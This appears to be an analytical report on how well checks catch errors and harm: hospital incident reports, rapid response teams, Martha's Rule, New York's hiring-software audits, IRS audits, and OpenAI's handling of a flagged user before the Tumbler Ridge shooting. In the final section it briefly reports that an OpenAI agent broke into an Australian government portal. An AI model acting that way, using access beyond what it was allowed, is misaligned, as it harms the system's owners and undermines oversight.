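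This works only if each kind of harm has a fair chance of being reported. In the 2008 sample, staff had reported every patient fall but only one of 17 events related to catheters, such as infections. Falls are sudden and visible, and many hospitals train staff to report them. If staff regard catheter infections as routine, a hundred more of them may not produce a useful report. Woodward also warns that health services direct money and effort according to the number of reports, so rarely reported harms may receive too little of both. Several hospital administrators made a similar point to HHS OIG in 2012, giving blood clots as an example of harm that is harder to detect than a fall.

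A low capture rate would also be less worrying if staff recorded mainly the harms that better care could have prevented. If 43% of the 266 events were preventable, that makes about 114. Hospitals captured about 82% of these if all 94 captured events were preventable, but close to none if all 94 were unavoidable. The actual share cannot be calculated from the totals, because they do not show which captured events were preventable.

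There is some evidence against the best case. In 2018, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, and in 2008 they captured only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Staff who report selectively might be expected to report severe events first, although these are not necessarily preventable.

An expected complication may also be preventable. Some patients will develop pressure sores even with good care, but a ward where the number doubles has a problem that staff would not see from any single case. Hospitals can record such events briefly, review them in batches, and investigate fully only if they see an unusual pattern. In the 2012 study, three of the five changes that followed reports came from such reviews.

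Regularly reviewing randomly chosen records measures harm better than trying to get staff to report everything. Incident reports are more useful for explaining what happened. Administrators said they valued the reports for this because the people involved can describe details that other methods miss.

### Software that looks for harm

Software can search records for signs of harm without waiting for anyone to report it. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Real-time EHR monitoring yields strong, actionable data on health care safety* describes programs that run inside electronic patient records and can detect hundreds of kinds of harm as they occur. The center says early adopters have made dramatic gains in safety. But the center promotes the technology, and those gains do not show how much harm the programs miss or how often they raise false alarms.

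The 2025 study gives a rough idea of how much automated detection already contributed in 2018. Real-time monitoring, which includes automated alerts for conditions such as sepsis, flagged 40% of the 94 captured events, or about 38. That is 14% of all 266 events.

Such software could help most when staff see harm but do not recognise it as harm, since the software does not rely on their judgement. It may do less for the 20% of missed events that were hard to distinguish from the patient's disease, because the record itself may be ambiguous. Even if software doubled the number of captured events, later patients would be little safer unless hospitals also investigated more of them.

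A hospital can test the software by having clinicians review a random sample of records without seeing its alerts. Comparing their findings with the alerts shows what harm the software misses and how much work is wasted on false alerts. The federal government's own measurements still rely on human review. For AHRQ's *Quality and Safety Review System (QSRS)*, trained staff read patients' records after their stay and answer standard questions about what happened.

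## Emergency calls for deteriorating hospital patients

When a patient on an ordinary ward deteriorates and the usual care is not enough, staff can call a rapid response team, also known as a medical emergency team, which brings intensive care expertise to the bedside. Unlike an incident report, which usually comes after the harm, this call can come in time to prevent it. A large randomised trial of these teams in Australia found no clear benefit, but staff often hadn't called the team, so the trial provides little evidence about what a team can do once it arrives.

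### How the teams work

Hospital patients' vital signs, such as pulse and breathing, often worsen for about six hours before a serious event, according to *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, a study of remote rapid response teams. Rapid response teams are meant to intervene during those hours. The first one started work at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney in 1989, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies.

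Hospitals give ward staff written criteria for calling the team. Bachmann, Michimura and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of timely medical emergency team activation*, list those of the university hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Staff there should call if a patient's airway is threatened or if any one of these is true:

- fewer than 6 or more than 36 breaths a minute
- oxygen saturation below 90%
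- a heart rate below 40 or above 140
- systolic blood pressure of 90 or less
- a score below 13 on a standard scale of consciousness

They can also call simply because they are worried. An intensive care doctor and nurse are available at all hours to respond.

Other hospitals use an early warning score, which gives points for each abnormal sign and adds them up. A nurse calls for help when the total reaches a set level. In either system, somebody has to measure the signs, notice that they meet the criteria and make the call.

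### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen and colleagues, 2005) reported the Australian MERIT trial, which randomly assigned 12 hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team and 11 to carry on as usual, then compared them over six months. The main outcome was how many patients had a cardiac arrest, died unexpectedly or had an unplanned admission to intensive care.

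| Per 1,000 admissions | Usual care | With a team |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for an emergency team | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome (any of the three events) | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Hospitals with a team made almost three times as many emergency calls. They had slightly fewer bad outcomes of every kind, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64 for the main outcome). Among patients who met the calling criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%. According to Difonzo, staff identified the criteria in several patients less than 15 minutes before the event, which left the team little time to help.

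### How rare calls can hide a benefit

A team can prevent an event only if the patient meets the criteria beforehand and somebody calls. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial in children, notes that fewer than half of the MERIT patients who went to intensive care urgently had met the criteria. Suppose the same was true of all the events in the trial, and that a team prevents half of the events in patients it reaches. The overall reduction would then be:

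0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5%

If a team halved the risk for the patients it sees, the main outcome would fall from 5.86 to about 5.4 per 1,000 admissions, close to the 5.31 in the hospitals with a team. The trial's results are therefore equally compatible with an effect of that size and with no effect.

At this rate of calling, even a team that prevented every event in the patients it reached would have reduced events by only 15%. MERIT was much too small to detect that. Based on the trial's p-value, the difference between the two groups would have had to be roughly 40% to be statistically significant. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* attributes the trial's low power to the small number of hospitals and the large differences between them.

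The 30% may underestimate how often staff called, because it leaves out patients who avoided intensive care. For example, 100 patients might meet the criteria and need intensive care unless the team helps. If staff call for 46 of them and the team keeps half of those out of intensive care, 77 patients will be admitted there, and staff will have called for 23 of them, or 30%. But a team sometimes sends a patient to intensive care who would otherwise have stayed on the ward, which makes the share look higher.

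Such transfers also make the main outcome harder to interpret. Moving a patient to intensive care may be the right decision, but MERIT counted every unplanned admission there as a failure, and these admissions were by far the most common of the three events in the outcome.

The result may also have causes other than missed calls. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell across the two groups combined, so the hospitals without a new team may have been improving too. The calling criteria may also have been poor at identifying patients at risk. The EPOCH protocol favours this explanation, and adds that staff in both groups referred about 90% of patients who met the criteria to intensive care teams. That is hard to reconcile with the 30%, unless it includes ordinary referrals as well as emergency calls. If it does, many patients in both groups got expert help without an emergency call, so making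 one would have added less.

More preparation might have produced more calls. The hospital in the surgery study spent 12 months preparing its staff and had 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, while hospitals in MERIT spent four months and had 8.7 per 1,000 admissions. Long-term mortality after major surgery fell. But this was a single hospital, and patients recovering from major surgery probably need the team more often than the average patient. Difonzo also cites meta-analyses in which hospitals with teams had fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care and fewer deaths, but no clear change in intensive care admissions. Teams probably do some good, although MERIT did not show this.

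### Missed and delayed calls

Nine of the studies in Difonzo's review measured how often staff made an emergency call late or not at all for patients who met the criteria for one. The rates ranged from 21.4% to 57%, and the delays from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

Much of this variation may come from how researchers choose their patients. Bachmann and colleagues studied 3,214 patients in Bern for whom staff called the team between 2012 and 2019. Half (49.9%) had already met the criteria in the previous 24 hours. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016) found in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* that staff at a Portuguese hospital had failed to call in time in 22.1% of 285 activations. Such studies can measure delays, but they leave out every patient for whom nobody called. Researchers who start from cardiac arrests and deaths can find some of those patients, but not the ones who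 recovered without help.

Patients tend to do worse when the call is delayed. In Bern, each additional hour between the first abnormal sign and the call was associated with 3% higher odds of dying within 30 days. If that rate held, a 12-hour delay would raise the odds by about 43%. In a later analysis of the MERIT data, which Difonzo describes, patients with a delayed call had 1.8 times the odds of dying. Earlier calls might not have saved them all. Bachmann and colleagues adjusted for age, cancer and type of admission, but they could adjust for severity of illness only among patients who went to intensive care. Staff may also have been slower to call for patients they already expected to die.

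Statistics on missed calls leave out deterioration that nobody records. In six of the studies in Difonzo's review, the recording rate for breathing was only 14% to 17%, although breathing is one of the usual criteria for a call. Kolic and colleagues found that staff had miscalculated the early warning score for 18.9% of patients, and made more mistakes when the score was high.

### Why staff do not call

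Nurses are used to calling the patient's own doctor first. In a survey of Canadian nurses that Difonzo cites, 75.9% would alert the responsible doctor before calling the emergency team, and 15.4% mentioned fear of criticism. In another study, 62% of nurses named the doctor covering the ward as the main barrier to calling. Doctors also hesitate to call. Boniatti and colleagues found delays in 29.2% of doctors' calls, compared with 17.6% of nurses' calls.

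*Why do healthcare professionals fail to escalate*, a review of interviews and similar research, links nurses' fear of criticism partly to dismissive responses from members of the emergency team. If the team makes a nurse feel foolish over an unnecessary call, the nurse may wait longer before calling again.

Heavy workloads can also interfere with both checking patients and responding to calls. In one study, staff were less likely during busy periods and at night to check patients as often as the protocol required. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* describes a Nigerian teaching hospital where nobody from the team came to 11 of 95 calls. Those who missed a call said they had been busy with other clinical duties. Encouraging staff there to call more often would have helped little without more people to respond.

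In a study by Shearer and colleagues, 51.8% of staff who had not called the emergency team believed they had the situation under control, and some of them may have been right. This was the most common reason for not calling.

### Justified and harmful overrides

Drug safety alerts raise the same difficulty. Prescribing software warns a doctor about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can usually override the warning. An override is justified if, for example, the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or the doctor has already arranged the blood tests that make the combination acceptable. An override without a good reason is unjustified, and it is harmful if the patient then suffers the injury the warning was meant to prevent.

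The override rate doesn't show whether doctors heed the warnings that matter. Suppose the software issues 1,000 warnings, 20 of them about a real danger, and doctors override 900. The override rate is 90% whether they heeded all 20 or overrode all 20. To find out, a hospital can have pharmacists check a random sample of overridden warnings against the patients' records. The pharmacists should judge each decision by what the doctor knew at the time, since the patient's outcome doesn't reliably show whether the override was reasonable.

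A doctor who has dismissed dozens of pointless alerts may also dismiss an important one without reading it, a problem known as alert fatigue. Removing the least useful alerts may make doctors more likely to act on the rest, but those alerts would have caught a few real dangers.

Rapid response teams face a similar trade-off when they let staff call out of concern alone. In Bern, concern was the most common reason for a call (951 of 3,214 calls). Of these patients, 33.6% then moved to intensive or intermediate care, compared with 56.3% of patients with another reason for the call. But that was still about 320 patients who needed a higher level of care, and many of them might have waited longer if the hospital had relied on measurements alone.

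### Better monitoring

Measuring vital signs at fixed times is a simple way to find more patients who need help. Ludikhuize and colleagues compared wards that measured them three times a day with wards that left the timing to staff. Nurses on the wards with fixed times calculated the early warning score properly in 70% of cases, compared with 2% on the other wards, and they called the emergency team more reliably.

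Hospitals may also improve with practice. Calzavacca and colleagues found that the share of calls that were delayed at one hospital fell from 40.3% to 22% over the five years after it introduced a team. *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* looked at patients who died on surgical wards between 2010 and 2019. The share who experienced missed or late care fell from 40% to 20% and then to 11% as the hospital introduced and developed its system. In both studies, care may have been improving for other reasons.

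Automated monitoring has not always led to more calls, even though it should make them less dependent on busy nurses. In a study described by Difonzo, Tirkkonen and colleagues compared ordinary wards with wards that had automated monitors. Records on the monitored wards were much fuller, with a breathing rate for 75% of patients, compared with 17% on ordinary wards. Yet staff on the monitored wards failed to call the team for 81% of the patients who met the criteria, compared with 53% on ordinary wards.

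Better records alone could produce most of this difference, even if monitors did not make staff less attentive. On the ordinary wards, staff called for 47% of the patients with a recorded warning sign. If monitors doubled the number of such patients and staff still called only for the same ones, the share for whom staff failed to call would rise from 53% to about 77%. The additional warnings would have neither helped nor harmed patients. A trial of automated alerts therefore needs to record how often staff acted on them. Otherwise, a result of no benefit would be as hard to interpret as MERIT's.

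### Martha's Rule

England has tried to increase emergency calls by letting patients and families make them. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family had repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff can ask for an urgent review by a different team if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is listening. When a relative makes the call, a nurse does not have to bypass a doctor. Staff should also ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse.

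Between September 2024 and March 2026, hospitals received 13,481 calls, according to NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026).

| Caller | Calls | About acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Calls from staff were about twice as likely as calls from relatives to be about acute deterioration, but relatives called so much more often that they made most of these calls. Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer or a referral to specialists and 1,930 to some other change in treatment. Together, these 2,504 calls were 19% of all calls. The changes varied considerably in importance. About 200 patients went to intensive or high-dependency care, while 444 of the other changes were investigations such as scans and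 blood tests. Another 3,340 calls raised a different clinical concern, such as delayed medication, and some of these were presumably useful too.

The calls seem to reach patients whom the early warning score misses. From June 2025, hospitals recorded whether the last score before a call was high enough to trigger a review on its own. It was too low in 1,816 of 2,255 cases (81%), and 1,248 of those calls still led to a change in care. In the other 439 cases, the score was high enough, but either the normal process had not been followed or the caller was not satisfied with the response. Those calls led to a change in care for 360 patients.

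These figures do not show how many patients would have come to harm without the call. Doctors might have made some of the changes a few hours later anyway, and NHS England advises caution in comparing the different ways of detecting deterioration. The daily question may be the most promising part of the scheme, because it doesn't require a worried patient to find a telephone number. It prompted 448 of the calls about acute deterioration, and 80% of these led to a change in care.

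The number of calls is still rising. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls by July 2026, including a record 1,678 that month. Part of the growth comes from new hospitals joining. Monthly calls per reporting site tripled from 1.7 in September 2024 to 5.1 in July 2025, but had reached only 5.5 by March 2026, perhaps because the new sites were still getting started. In March there was about one call for every 1,270 hospital admissions in England. Nobody has counted how many patients deteriorate while somebody's concerns go unheard, so it is unclear whether that rate is far too low or nearly high enough.

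More calls also mean more work for the people who answer them. An anonymous nurse in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) says her hospital had run a similar service for years and typically received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with real worries about a patient. As the rule has become better known, more people have called about complaints and waiting times. The national figures include 1,014 calls about non-clinical concerns. If such calls take up too much of the team's time, the team may respond more slowly to urgent ones.

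The NHS plans to extend Martha's Rule to all emergency departments by March 2028. A pilot in seven hospital trusts found that the rule could work there without additional clinical staff. But the trusts received only 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026, fewer than two a month each, so the pilot could hardly test what would happen if many people called. NIHR's *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* will examine patient outcomes, workload and unintended consequences. Estimating the activation rate would also require reviewing the records of patients who deteriorated without a call and asking their families whether they had been worried at the time.

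## Audits of hiring software in New York City and of US tax returns

Auditors can choose what to examine, so they do not have to wait for a complaint or an emergency call. New York City requires employers to have their hiring software audited for bias, but nobody knows how many employers the rule covers, so nobody can tell how many ignore it. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, audits only about one in 300 individual returns, but it has a fair idea of how much it misses because it picks some returns at random. A good defence of such rare audits is that fear of one may keep people honest, which would prevent errors even in returns the IRS never examines.

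### What New York requires of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set enforcement to begin on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains what employers must do. An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on a website. The employer must also tell candidates in the city that it uses the software, what the software assesses, and how to request a different selection process. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

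The auditor compares how the software treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Where the software selects candidates, the comparison is:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied with Local Law 144, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

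*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, notes that the rules largely leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some historical data, such as data from particular periods, as long as the summary discloses this.

### Employers that post nothing

DCWP's rules narrow the law. According to DLA Piper, they cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

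If a program scores 1,000 applicants and the employer rejects everyone outside the top 100, the law applies because the score alone decided the 900 rejections. The law doesn't apply if a recruiter looks at every application and is told to give the score the same weight as work experience, even when the recruiter seldom has time to disagree with the score.

Employers make this judgement themselves and do not have to report it. An employer that has decided it is exempt looks the same from outside as one that is breaking the law, since neither posts anything.

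For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for posted audits and notices at 391 employers. The students found audits at 18 of them (4.6%) and notices at 13 (3.3%). The share of employers violating the duty to post an audit could be anywhere from zero, if only those 18 used software covered by the law, to more than 95%, if all 391 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because finding no audit does not show that an employer has broken the law.

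Nearly all the audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Employers may have bought fair software, or those with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

### Two complaints and twelve test calls

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that it received only two about hiring software.

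The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints process by calling 311, the city's general hotline, and posing as people with a complaint. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, gives the number of calls as 12, which would mean nine failed to get through. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, but even 43% is poor for a system that depends on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

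A better hotline might not have produced many more complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part. Employers are supposed to notify them, and an employer that ignores this rule makes a complaint less likely.

DCWP also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how the results were posted. If all 17 were violations, DCWP had caught about 6%. A full investigation, which DCWP has declined to carry out, might not confirm all of them, but a few doubtful cases would not explain the difference between the two reviews. DCWP's staff had not used the department's own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

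These two tests measure separate steps between an error and its correction. If a quarter of telephone complaints reached DCWP and its staff recognised 6% of the violations in the cases they reviewed, the process would find about 1.5% of the violations that people phoned in. This is only a rough illustration, because people can also complain online and the 32 reviews did not start from complaints.

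The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had posted audits. Both reviews therefore left out every employer that had posted nothing, and the most serious violations are likely to be among those employers.

### Changes since the Comptroller's report

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to look beyond complaints. With two complaints in two years and a hotline that lost most of the test calls, it would probably have seen no such evidence even if violations were widespread. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of technical experts and closer reviews of posted audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to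 set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, although these recommendations were the most likely to show how much it was missing.

The department has since become more assertive. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. The law firm advises companies to list the hiring software they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says his AI strategy relies on enforcing existing laws, which would include Local Law 144.

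A bill introduced in the city council in May 2026 would create an office within DCWP, with an online portal, to handle complaints about AI. The portal should keep complaints from getting lost, but it would not help applicants who don't know that software rejected them. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees. If the study counts the employers that use such software and how they use it, it could supply part of the missing denominator.

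A more direct method would be for the department to take a random sample of employers in the city, with or without a posted audit, and use its legal powers to find out what hiring software they use and how much weight they give it. A few hundred cases would be enough to estimate roughly how many employers the law covers and how many of those comply.

### Who gets a tax audit

As of September 2025, the IRS had audited or was still auditing 510,375 of the 161.2 million individual returns for tax year 2021, or 0.3%, according to its *Data Book, 2025* (2026). Tax year 2021 is the most recent one that is normally closed to new audits.

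| Income on the return, tax year 2021 | Returns | Audited |
|---|---|---|
| No positive income | 2.9 million | 1.8% |
| Under $25,000 | 45.0 million | 0.5% |
| $25,000 to $500,000 | 110.1 million | 0.2% |
| $500,000 to $1 million | 1.8 million | 0.6% |
| $1 million to $5 million | 868,000 | 0.9% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 72,000 | 3.9% |
| $10 million or more | 51,000 | 6.6% |

People with very high incomes and some people with the lowest incomes face the most audits. About 44% of the audits were of returns that claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, although only a fifth of all returns claimed it.

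The IRS audited about 0.5% of individual returns for tax year 2016, and the rate will probably fall further. New audits of individual returns dropped 30% from fiscal year 2024 to 2025, according to a Treasury inspector general's report covered in CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged to Record High in FY 2025*. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more then fell by two-thirds, from 6,786 in fiscal 2025 to 2,264 in fiscal 2026.

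The audit rate understates how closely the IRS checks returns. Employers, banks and others sent it 4.5 billion reports of payments in fiscal 2025, and computers compare these with what people declare. That year the IRS closed 987,460 cases in which the figures did not match, about twice the number of audits of all kinds. This comparison is close to a complete check for salaries, but the IRS usually receives no report when a customer pays a plumber in cash.

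### Estimating errors in returns nobody audits

Of the IRS's closed audits of 2021 individual returns, 87% led to a change. Like the overturn rate for insurers' refusals, this rate is probably much higher than it would be if every case were reviewed, because the IRS mostly audits returns that look suspicious. A change doesn't always mean the taxpayer owed more, since some audits end in a refund.

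The IRS therefore also runs a programme of random audits, the National Research Program. It divides returns into groups, for example by income and type of business, and draws a random sample from each. It samples a larger share of returns from groups where it expects more errors, and weights each audited return by the number of returns it represents. If it samples one in 5,000 returns from a group, $200 of unreported tax on one of them adds $1 million to the national estimate. The method resembles the inspector general's random sample of insurers' refusals, but the IRS has repeated it over many years.

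A random sample corrects for the returns that nobody audits. It does not correct for income that the auditors fail to find, and the IRS makes a separate adjustment for that. The method goes back to Feinstein (1991), *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, and relies on differences between auditors. Suppose two auditors receive similar returns, and one finds an average of $1,000 in unreported income while the other finds $600. The second is probably missing at least 40%. A statistical model estimates each auditor's detection rate in this way, allowing for differences between the returns, and scales up the amounts found:

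estimated unreported income = unreported income found ÷ detection rate

The adjustment can be large. In an earlier version, based on audits of 1976 returns, the IRS multiplied the income that auditors had found without outside reports by 3.28, which implied that they had found only about 30% of such income.

Comparing auditors with one another cannot show what even the best of them miss. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compared random audits with other evidence about offshore accounts and privately held businesses, and found that the audits seldom detected these more sophisticated kinds of evasion. It estimates that the top 1% by income fail to report more than 20% of their income, and that random audits miss about six percentage points of this.

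With these adjustments, the IRS can estimate how much of the missing tax it recovers. Its *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) projects that people and companies failed to pay $696 billion on time, and that late payments and enforcement will bring in $90 billion of that, or 13%. Audits account for only part of that $90 billion. By September 2025, the IRS had recommended $9.3 billion in additional tax from audits of 2021 returns of all types. That is less than 2% of the $539 billion in underreported tax it projected for 2022, though audits of some of the largest companies were still open.

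The projection relies heavily on random audits of returns from 2014 to 2016 and assumes that people still misreport each kind of income at about the same rate. If people have cheated more since the recent cuts because audits are rarer, the projection will not show it until the IRS analyses newer random audits.

### Can the threat of an audit keep people honest?

Correcting 2% of errors would be respectable if the check had already prevented most of the errors that would otherwise have occurred, just as a city with few burglaries does not need many arrests for burglary. This is the best argument for a check that rarely acts, and the correction rate cannot refute it because that rate is calculated only from errors that happened.

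The standard economic model of tax evasion, from Allingham and Sandmo's *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), treats cheating as a gamble. In a simplified version, someone can save an amount of tax T by hiding income. With probability p the tax agency finds out and collects the tax plus a penalty of f times the tax. Cheating pays on average if:

(1 − p) × T > p × f × T, or p < 1 ÷ (1 + f)

The US penalty for civil tax fraud is 75% of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself, so cheating saves money on average whenever the chance of detection is below 57%. At an audit rate of 0.3%, the penalty would have to be more than 300 times the unpaid tax for cheating to lose money on average. Yet the IRS projects that people and companies pay about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time.

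Some people pay the tax they owe because they are honest, and others because they overestimate the risk of an audit or worry about prosecution. But much of the explanation is that p, the chance of being caught, is far above 0.3% for most income. The IRS estimated from its audits of 2014 to 2016 returns that people misreported only 1% of income when their employer reported it and withheld the tax, but 55% of income about which the IRS received little or no information from others.

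*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) supports this explanation with an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the others. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that it would certainly audit their next return and others that there was a 50% chance it would.

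The first round of audits found almost no evasion in income that employers or banks had reported, but people had concealed more than a third of the income that only they could report. Earlier audits and threatening letters each led people to declare more of this income, but had no effect on income that others had reported, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

The experiment assigned audits and letters at random, so it is strong evidence that audits can deter tax evasion. It is weaker evidence that a 0.3% audit rate does, because the letters announced a 50% or 100% chance of an audit, and a taxpayer who responds to that may ignore a 0.3% chance.

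Threats of an audit can also backfire. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) describes a similar experiment in Minnesota, where the state wrote to a random group of taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. People with low and middle incomes reported more than a comparison group, particularly if they had opportunities to evade, while people with high incomes reported less. Slemrod and colleagues suggest that wealthy taxpayers with professional advisers may treat an audit as a negotiation and the return as their opening offer.

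### Errors that a threat cannot prevent

Deterrence works best on people who know they are breaking a rule, could easily follow it, expect to be caught and would be penalized themselves. A restaurant owner who leaves cash sales out of the books meets the first two conditions, and frequent audits with heavy penalties can create the other two.

Someone who makes a mistake without knowing it does not meet the first condition. The IRS checks returns for arithmetic and clerical errors before it pays refunds, so it is much more likely to catch them this way than through an audit. It still sent 951,789 notices about nearly 1.2 million such errors on the 2024 returns it processed in fiscal 2025. Heavier penalties might reduce unintended errors by persuading some people to check their sums or pay an accountant, but only where more care would reveal the mistake. The Australian students who had reported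 their income correctly could not have avoided a false debt by being more careful, and the officials who sent the demands did not have to pay for the errors.

Both kinds of error occur under Local Law 144. An employer may not know that its hiring software disadvantages women, and fear of a penalty will not make the software fairer until someone measures the bias. But employers deliberately choose whether to commission an audit, so in theory a credible threat could persuade them to do it. A company that ignored the law for a year could owe nearly $550,000 for a single continuing violation.

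Enforcement up to mid-2025 may have discouraged employers from publishing audits. DCWP reviewed only audits that companies had posted, so an employer that published an imperfect audit was more likely to attract attention than one that published nothing. An employer could also avoid the audit requirement by giving the software's score slightly less weight, or by recording that it did.

The Comptroller's report may itself have had some deterrent effect. DLA Piper responded by urging clients to list their hiring software, check existing audits and keep records of their compliance. DCWP could test whether such warnings work by sending letters to a random half of a list of large employers, as the Danish tax authority did with taxpayers, and comparing how many in each half post an audit. It would also have to inspect some of the employers that still posted nothing, because a letter might prompt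 them to change their paperwork so that the law no longer applied.

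## Warnings passed from AI companies to the authorities

AI companies sometimes discover a danger that they cannot deal with themselves. If a user seems to be planning a shooting, the company can close the account but cannot visit the user's home. If one of its AI agents breaks into someone else's computer, only the owner can check the damage and repair it. The next check is a warning to the police or the victim, which works only if the company sends it and the recipient acts on it. OpenAI sent no warning before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. It sent a late warning after one of its agents broke into an Australian government portal that June.

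### From a flagged account to a mass shooting

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge described scenarios of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated monitoring flagged the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave this account in a letter to Canadian ministers (O'Leary, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to contact the police, but the managers decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but said the case did not meet its threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

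The user then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. According to a journalist who read large parts of the chat history, the user was still talking to ChatGPT on 10 February 2026, the day of the attack (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). She killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

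| Step | First account, June 2025 | Second account, until February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covered the account | Yes | Presumably |
| Something triggered a review | Yes, an automated flag | Not known |
| Reviewers judged the danger correctly | Some staff saw a real threat, but managers disagreed | No known review |
| Somebody carried out a remedy | A ban, but no call to the police | None before the attack |

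OpenAI says it did not know of the second account until after the shooting, but it has not told the journalist whether its systems ever flagged the account. The classifiers may have missed the messages, a flag may have been waiting for review, or a reviewer may have dismissed it without realising who the user was. Each failure would need a different fix.

The ban was a weak remedy because the user could get round it by opening a new account. It also made the user harder to track, since a reviewer who came across the second account would not have seen the history that had alarmed staff in June.

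Nobody can tell whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had about eight months to act, and British Columbia's premier said it looked as though OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter’s Secret ChatGPT Account* (2026). But local officers already knew the shooter was unstable, because they had attended a fire she started at the family's home (TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026)). Descriptions of gun violence might have changed their view of her, or the police might have filed the report without taking further action.

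### Whether OpenAI would refer the account today

By the time of the February letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI treats the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

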